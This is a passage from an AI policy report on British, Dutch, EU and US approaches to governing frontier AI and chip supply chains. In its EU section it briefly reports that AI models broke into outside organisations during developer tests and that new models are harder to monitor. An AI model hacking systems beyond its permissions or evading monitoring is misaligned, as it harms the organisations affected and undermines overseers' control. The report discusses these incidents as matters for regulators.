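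Compulsion could also make access worse in some respects. Anthropic voluntarily gave its testers classifier data and early safeguards, whereas a company under orders might hand over only what the law listed. A good law could list these things, but it would need frequent updating. As eWeek points out, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the duty covered only the model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access, like the one involved in the July incident.

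These are reasons to write a narrow law rather than none. The law could require developers to give AISI any model to be sold in Britain for testing before release, in the form AISI requests. The leading developers would mostly have to continue what they say they already do, so the law would change little at first, but it would make it harder for them to stop.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in summer 2026, is seeking an international agreement first. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November.

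According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would rest on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

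AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and developers. The third guardrail addresses the problem AISI had in September, but it does not yet specify who would choose the experts or whether a company could refuse them. In Liu and Turobov's terms, the compact is still an aspiration, a goal with no instrument for reaching it.

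Burnham's interest in AI has grown. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham or his team. By the end of November, Burnham had created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and his government's Budget had committed another £500 million to frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He had also raised the risks of AI with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

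AISI may deserve some of the credit. Burnham asked its directors to publish the briefing they had sent him, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A government without its own experts would have had to hear this from the companies or from campaigners. But Burnham had other reasons to worry, including a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he said AI had probably assisted. He had also been promoting a global agreement since September, so the letter cannot have been the original cause.

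Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham thinks common international principles should come before further British legislation, for which there is no timetable. There is a good argument for this order. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. If many countries required the same tests, a developer could not avoid them by skipping Britain. Shared rules would also expose Britain to less retaliation than a law of its own.

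However, the compact needs the cooperation of the governments that are hardest to persuade. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that President Trump has rejected global AI rules. If the compact has to come before British legislation, the American government can delay that legislation by refusing to sign. Britain will then have given up the option of acting alone and gained nothing in return.

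Waiting is also risky. In less than eight months in 2026, the best AI models went from completing an attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts to breaking into a much more secure one every time. The G20 summit is almost a year away, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then. A British duty to submit models for testing would be an obvious first step.

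## Whether controlling a critical supplier gives leverage: the Netherlands and ASML

Britain and the EU had to ask American companies for access to their models, whereas the Dutch government can restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. *Challenges to Chokepoints* (Dylan, 2026) draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials and uses ASML to test whether a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage. If ASML doesn't give the Netherlands leverage, weaker chokepoints probably won't help other middle powers either.

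### What ASML makes

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the silicon wafers that become chips. The chipmaker coats a wafer with a light-sensitive material, and the machine projects a pattern onto it. The light hardens or softens the coating where it lands. The chipmaker washes off the soft parts, etches the uncovered surface and strips off the rest of the coating. A modern chip can go through this cycle more than 80 times as its layers are built up.

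ASML sells two main types of machine, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). EUV light has a shorter wavelength, so it can print finer patterns. The comparison below draws on Dylan and on the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which argues for tighter controls on sales to China.

| | DUV immersion | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength of the light | 193 nanometres | 13.5 nanometres |
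| Chip generations | "40 nm" to "7 nm" | "5 nm" and newer |
| ASML's share of world shipments | About 90% | 100% |
| Approximate price | $55–80 million | $150–400 million |
| Dutch policy on sales to China | Allows some, under licence | Has banned them since 2019 |

The older DUV immersion machines can also make some advanced chips, because a chipmaker can expose the same layer two, three or four times to print finer features than a single exposure allows. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. The method is wasteful, and the American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC and that as few as 20% of the chips work. But Chinese companies have been willing to pay, so the US government wanted to stop them from buying the older machines too.

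### Why nobody can readily replace it

Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, striking each one twice and heating it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, guided by mirrors with hundreds of layers, each only nanometres thick. Only the German company Zeiss can make these mirrors. ASML also sends its own engineers to work with the machines, and some of what they know comes only from experience, so a rival with a complete set of blueprints would still lack it.

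The main alternative is to stamp the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. Canon has invested in this for years, but the stamps wear out too quickly for the most advanced chips. Nikon is ASML's only competitor in DUV immersion lithography.

ASML also owes its monopoly to American decisions. After Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel created a consortium to continue the work. The consortium merged with a European one that ASML had helped to found, but tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, then bought the leading American lithography company in 2001. This left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

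ASML still relies heavily on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, another subsidiary makes measuring tools in San Jose, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML's machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software.

### The foreign direct product rule

These connections matter because American export law can apply to goods made in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can require a licence for a foreign product if it was made with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with them. The rule can apply even if the product contains no American parts and never passes through the United States.

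A related rule, *de minimis*, covers foreign goods that do contain controlled American parts. Goods with only a small share of such parts are normally exempt, but if the Commerce Department sets the threshold at 0%, the rule applies to goods with even a single controlled part.

ASML would ordinarily need only the Dutch government's permission to sell a machine built in the Netherlands to a factory in Shanghai. If either American rule applies, it also needs an American licence. ASML could hardly ignore this requirement, since it would face American penalties and could not build EUV machines without Cymer's light source.

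### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urged its allies to do the same. American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, lost business in China. ASML could still sell its immersion machines there. Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department said allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game" and called the controls a "down payment". The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that Washington couldn't simply impose changes because "the Americans need us too".

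President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch to limit exports of immersion machines. Japan also agreed to restrictions. The governments never published the terms.

In June 2023 the Dutch government issued its export controls, which were based on overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. ASML needed a licence to export machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better, which meant its three most advanced immersion models. But in September the government granted licences that let ASML keep shipping them to China until January 2024.

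Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy more machines. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion sales from 26% to 45%.

In October 2023 the United States applied the 0% threshold to somewhat less precise machines, with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. The United States was now regulating Dutch products that the Dutch government had chosen not to restrict.

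In November, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, about the surge in sales. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink too, because the size of the sales had surprised the Dutch government. The government revoked the licences for two of the models in January 2024.

In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licensing to the machines the American rule covered, and the United States stopped applying its rule to them. That December, the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries.

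Even so, China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of these machines that year, worth $5–7 billion. The United States got the Dutch to adopt its policy only after China had built up a large stock.

### Leverage or patience?

The United States clearly influenced the Netherlands. Dylan asked former officials whether the Dutch would have imposed the controls at the same time without American pressure, and their answers suggested that they would not have. One former American official said that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

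There is also some evidence that the Dutch influenced the United States. Washington restricted its own companies first, partly to win over the Dutch. It then waited months for the Dutch controls and let ASML sell many machines in the meantime. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch in one way, because they could tell China that Washington had forced them to act.

Interviewees named several reasons for this besides ASML itself. The Dutch had a "small but smart" team of officials who could argue technical details with their American counterparts. They worked closely with ASML, including in some joint calls and negotiations. Rutte and his national security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, also gave the matter their personal attention. A country with the same company but less expertise and determination would probably have done worse.

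Dylan thinks the Dutch had much less leverage than it appears. The United States would not have restricted its own toolmakers unless it expected this to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had also agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay was planned. This second argument is weaker, since the Dutch could have won the slow timetable in the talks.

The Biden administration could have used the foreign direct product rule against Dutch machines from the beginning, and one former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Dylan found that the administration held back mainly because of its commitment to its alliances, though some officials had also worried that allies would redesign their products without American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

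The study is a preview of a longer paper, based on only a few weeks of research and a few interviewees. All of them are former officials looking back on their own decisions, and they may prefer to remember that they held back out of friendship. The interviews show that owning a chokepoint did not by itself frighten Washington, but the Dutch never threatened to stop supplying machines, so the interviews cannot show what a serious threat would have done.

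The treatment of Japan partly supports the officials' account. Japan's lithography companies are far less dominant than ASML, yet the United States negotiated with Japan in the same way as with the Netherlands. But Japan is an important supplier of other chipmaking equipment, so the comparison is far from perfect.

### A harder American line in 2026

American restraint has weakened as Washington has come to care less about its allies' consent, roughly as one would expect if that restraint came mainly from goodwill. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all DUV immersion machines to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington expanded the foreign direct product rule.

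Current Dutch policy is much looser. Van Gerven (2026) explains in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that ASML needs licences to sell its more advanced immersion models to certain Chinese companies, but can still supply other parts of the Chinese market. The Dutch government also lets ASML service machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months.

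A version of the bill that Baumgartner (2026) proposed in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give allies 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension. It would let the United States lift its controls on an ally that adopted matching ones, much as it did in September 2024, but would require it to reimpose them if the ally weakened its rules through its licensing practices. Granting licences like those of September 2023 would therefore be risky. The bill would also remove much of the discretion that Biden's officials had used in the Netherlands' favour.

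The Dutch have responded mainly with diplomacy. In June the new trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby Congress, a trip he called "exceptional" (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). On the same visit he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). Joining may have earned the Netherlands some goodwill, but it did not get the bill withdrawn.

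By late November the Dutch tone was sharper. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). If the bill became law, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden then backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany has its own reasons, since two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

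The outcome is still open. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year. Later that day, congressional negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Sjoerdsma left for Washington again on 9 December, with a vote possible that week.

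If Congress drops or softens the bill, Dutch influence may not be the reason, because Gallego and other Americans have their own objections. The bill's progress so far is better evidence of how much leverage the Dutch have. ASML matters more to the AI industry now than it did in 2022, and AI demand helped it to record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Yet American pressure on the Dutch has not eased, which suggests that controlling a valuable chokepoint is not enough to prevent it. But Congress is also more worried about Chinese chipmaking than it was in 2022, and that may have kept the pressure up.

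### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions before a chokepoint gives it meaningful leverage. They can serve as a test for any supplier:

1. **Substitution:** Would the leading power find it hard to replace the supplier?
2. **Relative cost:** Would the leading power lose more than the middle power if supplies stopped?
3. **Endurance:** Could the middle power withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for long enough to matter?

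ASML easily passes the substitution test for EUV machines, and probably for immersion machines too.

The relative cost is harder to judge. The United States would probably lose more in absolute terms, given how much its companies are spending on AI data centres. But the losses would build slowly, because chipmakers could keep using their existing machines, at least until the machines needed servicing. The Dutch also couldn't aim an embargo at the United States alone, because most leading AI chips come from Taiwan and ASML would have to stop supplying factories there.

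The embargo would also hurt the Dutch. Dylan estimates that ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. At $150–400 million each, a year without EUV sales would cost it $10–28 billion. The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Carrying out the threat would therefore cost ASML more than giving in, which makes the threat hard to believe. An embargo might still make sense if the Dutch expected a brief one to prevent years of American demands.

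The Netherlands is poorly placed to outlast the United States in a dispute. The United States could withhold light sources and design software, then apply pressure through finance or security. One interviewee said "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out". Dylan attributes this to what Strange calls structural power. Because American companies dominate chip design and supply so much else, the US government nearly always has another way to put pressure on a chip supplier.

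A country may not need to meet all these conditions to win modest demands. The Dutch met only some of them in 2023 and still got a gradual timetable from an administration that wanted their cooperation. The conditions better describe what a country needs to make a determined superpower give way.

### Taiwan and China

TSMC seems at first to give Taiwan even more leverage than ASML gives the Netherlands. Its American customers would need years to replace it, although it already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. A stoppage would also affect them much sooner than a shortage of lithography machines would, because they constantly need new chips.

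But Taiwan has at least as much to lose and is even less able to withstand retaliation. TSMC uses American technology, so Washington can restrict its sales, and has done so. Most of the AI chips that China's Huawei shipped in 2025 used TSMC parts it had stockpiled before American sanctions took effect. Chatham House adds that TSMC also faces the risk of instability between China and Taiwan. TSMC gives the United States a strong reason to protect Taiwan, but because Taiwan relies on American support to deter China, it would be reckless to cut off American companies, and the United States has very little reason to fear that it will.

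Stanford FSI's warning that customers look for alternatives after a threat has a precedent. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). ASML would be much harder to replace than a chemical supplier.

China's control of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, shows that a chokepoint can worry the American government. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that China had "cornered the market" and could hold this dependence "over our head". Although rare earths are much simpler products than EUV machines, China can withstand American retaliation far better than the Netherlands or Taiwan could, because it has a huge economy and does not rely on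 the United States for its defence.

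## Whether European rules change how AI is built elsewhere

The EU has leverage over AI companies because they want to sell to its roughly 450 million consumers, whereas the Dutch government has leverage because it controls machines they need. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The law changes how AI is built elsewhere only if it leads a developer to train, test or secure a model differently for everyone, rather than just for Europeans.

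### What the AI Act asks of model developers

Some duties apply to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's summary, the company must write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The law presumes such risks in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of Belfield's proposed threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological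 and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

These duties are quite vague, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, follows it for each new model and reports the results to the AI Office. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

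The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral among the Code's signatories. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach". It also found no Chinese company on the first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025).

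xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the expensive part. If so, that chapter may mostly describe what frontier developers were doing anyway.

### A year without enforcement, then four months with it

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, so some developers were slow to comply. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an official who said in March that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including the training summary, which was already compulsory. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, but that grace period does not cover newer ones.

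Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or recall it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its legal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

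Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission chose companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

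Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. A company that doesn't answer can expect another request, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring that one.

The summer's security incidents were a harder case for the AI Office. During tests, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's had broken into three organisations. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's incident from a corporate blog post. But Commission officials quoted by Euronext said that both companies had told them before going public.

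The AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

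In September a European Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic might open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

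### Companies that cite the law

The best-known figures for a Brussels Effect in AI come from Thomson Reuters Foundation data on how 2,973 companies worldwide govern their use of AI. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible and significant, though "not yet broad-based".

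The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies in the sample have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, mention the AI Act. Roughly 96 of the 205 are outside the EU. They make up about 3% of the full sample, and only around 34 of them are American.

The share of the 2,973 companies that are European also matters. If it were 20%, the 109 EU companies that cite the Act would be 18% of all the EU companies, while the 96 non-EU companies that cite it would be only 4% of the non-EU total. Most companies outside the EU would then not cite the Act, even though they make up 47% of those that do.

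Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But the law also binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Many of the 96 companies may only be preparing to comply in Europe, which they would have to do even without a Brussels Effect.

A citation also doesn't show that any product changed. A company may mention the Act because it has redesigned a hiring tool, because its lawyers want to warn investors about fines, or because its existing policy happens to match. In the foundation's data, companies' practice seems to lag behind their policies. Only 12.4% of companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, treats the data as a sign of revival but concedes that "influence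 is not the same as impact".

Finally, most of the 96 companies use AI rather than build it. Even if all of them had rewritten their policies because of European rules, we would learn little about how OpenAI trains its next model.

### What frontier developers have changed

Developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models, provide more direct evidence. The Code requires one, but the leading signatories published their first frameworks before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California now requires such frameworks too, so later versions cannot be attributed to European rules alone.

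The AI Act may still have made these frameworks harder to weaken or abandon. To show that it improved them, someone would have to compare successive versions and find a commitment that appeared after the Code, closely resembled it and went beyond what California requires. Meta, which did not sign the Code, would be a useful comparison. The summer's hacking incidents involved Meta's models as well as those of two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Signing therefore made no obvious difference, but three companies are far too few to show whether it has an effect.

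Delayed releases are easier to observe, but their causes are harder to identify. The delays in Britain showed that the AI Act is not the only cause, and other European laws can also delay releases. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 under a licence that withheld the rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people living in the EU and companies based there. The AI Act's duties for such models would not apply for another four months, and Meta's dispute with European regulators had largely been about training on personal data.

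The Brussels Times notes that American companies have also responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. These changes are not evidence that EU laws have a worldwide effect.

The clearest worldwide effect so far would be on what companies disclose, because a training summary published for Europeans can be read anywhere. If companies that for a year ignored the duty to publish these summaries do so after the August letters, enforcement will be the most likely reason. That would be real influence, and it would also show how much less a law can do when nobody enforces it. However, a company can publish a summary without changing the data it trains on.

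European rules may have larger effects on security and testing that outsiders can't see. The Commission has now asked developers how they act on outside safety recommendations, and their answers might reveal such effects, if the Commission ever publishes them.

### Doubts about the law as a model

Crum predicted that other governments would copy only parts of the law, because AI differs from earlier digital technologies in three ways. The risks of AI are much less certain than those in areas such as data protection, so regulators have to experiment. Companies have more reason to welcome regulation, since it can help customers trust their products. And the market for AI need not be as concentrated as the market for internet platforms.

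The last point applies better to companies that build applications than to frontier developers. The EU only has to influence a handful of frontier developers, which should make a worldwide effect on companies more likely. Crum's argument about uncertainty is stronger, and it mainly concerns governments.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, worry that the EU's AI Act will spread beyond Europe and that the EU will regret it. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This method suits faulty appliances but works badly for violations of rights that nobody can express as a number, or for practices that do little harm each time but a great deal in total. Companies also usually check their own compliance, so in practice their engineers decide what a right means in software.

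Countries that copied the Act would copy these weaknesses. The EU would then find it harder to correct them by treaty, particularly because it was pushing the Council of Europe's AI convention in the same direction. It would have spread its legal text at the expense of the values the text was meant to protect.

This argument is mainly about uses of AI that affect people's rights, but relying on companies to check themselves is a problem for frontier models too. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

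The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* makes a different criticism, that the Act leaves out too many dangers to be a good model. It divides malicious uses of AI into nine types and finds that the Act covers only state surveillance extensively and does not directly cover four others, including bioweapons. The finding on bioweapons seems a little harsh, because developers of the most advanced models have to address biological risks, though only under general duties. The paper explains more convincingly that the gaps exist because the EU left many dangers to its other laws, which a country that copied only the AI Act would not get.

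### Few copies abroad

Besides Peru's law, CEPA found only drafts in Canada and Brazil and a plan in Norway to adopt the AI Act itself. Norway's plan is weak evidence of persuasion because the country belongs to the European Economic Area and adopts most EU single-market law anyway. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Brazil's bill passed the Senate in late 2024, but only after industry got some of its high-risk provisions weakened.

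South Korea is the most interesting case because it has a large AI industry. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, uses the European vocabulary of risk and transparency but is much milder, as CEPA shows. A company with a "high-impact" system files a risk review with the science ministry and can choose to seek outside certification. Officials do most of their work after the product is on sale. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum for model developers is at least €15 million, about 700 times as much, and is far higher for a large company. The Korean law also comes with tax breaks and research money for domestic companies.

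South Korea evidently learned from the EU but left out the most demanding rules, much as Crum would expect. This adds little pressure on developers, since a company that satisfied European regulators would probably need to change little to satisfy Korean ones. CEPA's broader finding that no major economy outside Europe has adopted the full set of EU rules probably still holds, though its count is somewhat out of date because Vietnam has since passed a law that also sorts AI systems by risk.

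### The Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed a large part of the AI Act days before enforcement began. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed the European Parliament on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and entered into force on 27 July.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
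| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

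The Omnibus was partly a retreat, but it also added a ban that fills a gap the Elcano Royal Institute had criticised. The European Commission had proposed that the AI Office oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models. The AI Office now enforces the transparency rules and bans for systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

American pressure may have contributed to the postponement, but it probably did not decide it. Washington had tied tariff relief to changes in European digital rules, and Crum links early talk of a pause to that pressure and to similar complaints from European companies and politicians. But the Omnibus did not spare American frontier developers, whose duties stayed the same and became enforceable by the AI Office six days later. The postponed duties fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as on American technology companies.

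Lobbying by European industry fits that pattern better. So does the Elcano Royal Institute's view that the Omnibus was part of a broader drive for deregulation, at a time when European leaders were worried about competitiveness.

The Commission gave a more practical explanation, which was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to meet the high-risk duties were not ready. Many of the regulators were not ready either. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance. Developers of general-purpose models had the Code of Practice to follow and mostly dealt with a single regulator in Brussels, which would explain why their part of the law went ahead on time.

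Missing standards probably best explain which duties the EU postponed. The other explanations remain possible, because a government under less pressure might have pushed to finish the standards sooner, or begun applying the duties with imperfect ones.

### Authority, expertise or will

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because it lacked the expertise and staff to put them into practice, and perhaps the will to accept some confusion in the first year. It already had the authority, since the duties were law and delaying them took another law.

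The AI Office has a small staff for frontier models. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and in July the Commission announced 38 more to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Detailed rules for evaluating models and running cases that may end in fines took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Since then, the AI Office's known actions have relied on developers' answers to its questions rather than on its own tests.

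The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts question whether the law covers such research. The answer matters outside Europe because a company can hardly contain a dangerous test model for Europe alone. If the law does apply, it governs how American companies run experiments in America; otherwise, it is weakest at the stage where a change would be hardest to confine to Europe.

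A formal investigation would also test the EU's will. McNeil notes that large European antitrust fines on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump. The Commission may feel safer since the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reports that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely.

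There would be good evidence that the EU had changed how AI is built if OpenAI or Anthropic adopted a new safeguard only after the Commission demanded it, and then used it in its American laboratories too. A fine alone would not prove this. Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring soon after the summer's incidents, so a promise to the Commission to keep doing so would change little.

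## What the United States did to AI companies in 2026, and what limited it

The American government can do more to AI developers than any European government can. Most frontier developers are American companies, so it can give them orders directly, without closing its market to them or asking another country's permission. It is also a large customer, and its intelligence agencies employ experienced hackers.

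In 2026 the United States used these advantages against one company, Anthropic, in two disputes. Early in the year the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop its remaining restrictions on military uses of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to the company's two newest models, ten days after President Trump offered developers voluntary government testing.

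### The executive order of 2 June

White House officials drafted the executive order because they had become more worried about models like Anthropic's Mythos, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process that works roughly as follows:

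1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and agree on a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
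4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait much longer. But the process is voluntary, and the order gives no agency authority to require a licence or approval. Like Britain's AISI, the NSA cannot force a developer to take part or stop it from releasing a model that has alarmed the agency.

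The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work and only have to consult Commerce. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, will judge commercial AI models. The NSA presumably knows more than CAISI about how real attackers work, but developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold, and foreign developers may not want to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. The tests also cover only hacking, so they would not detect a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

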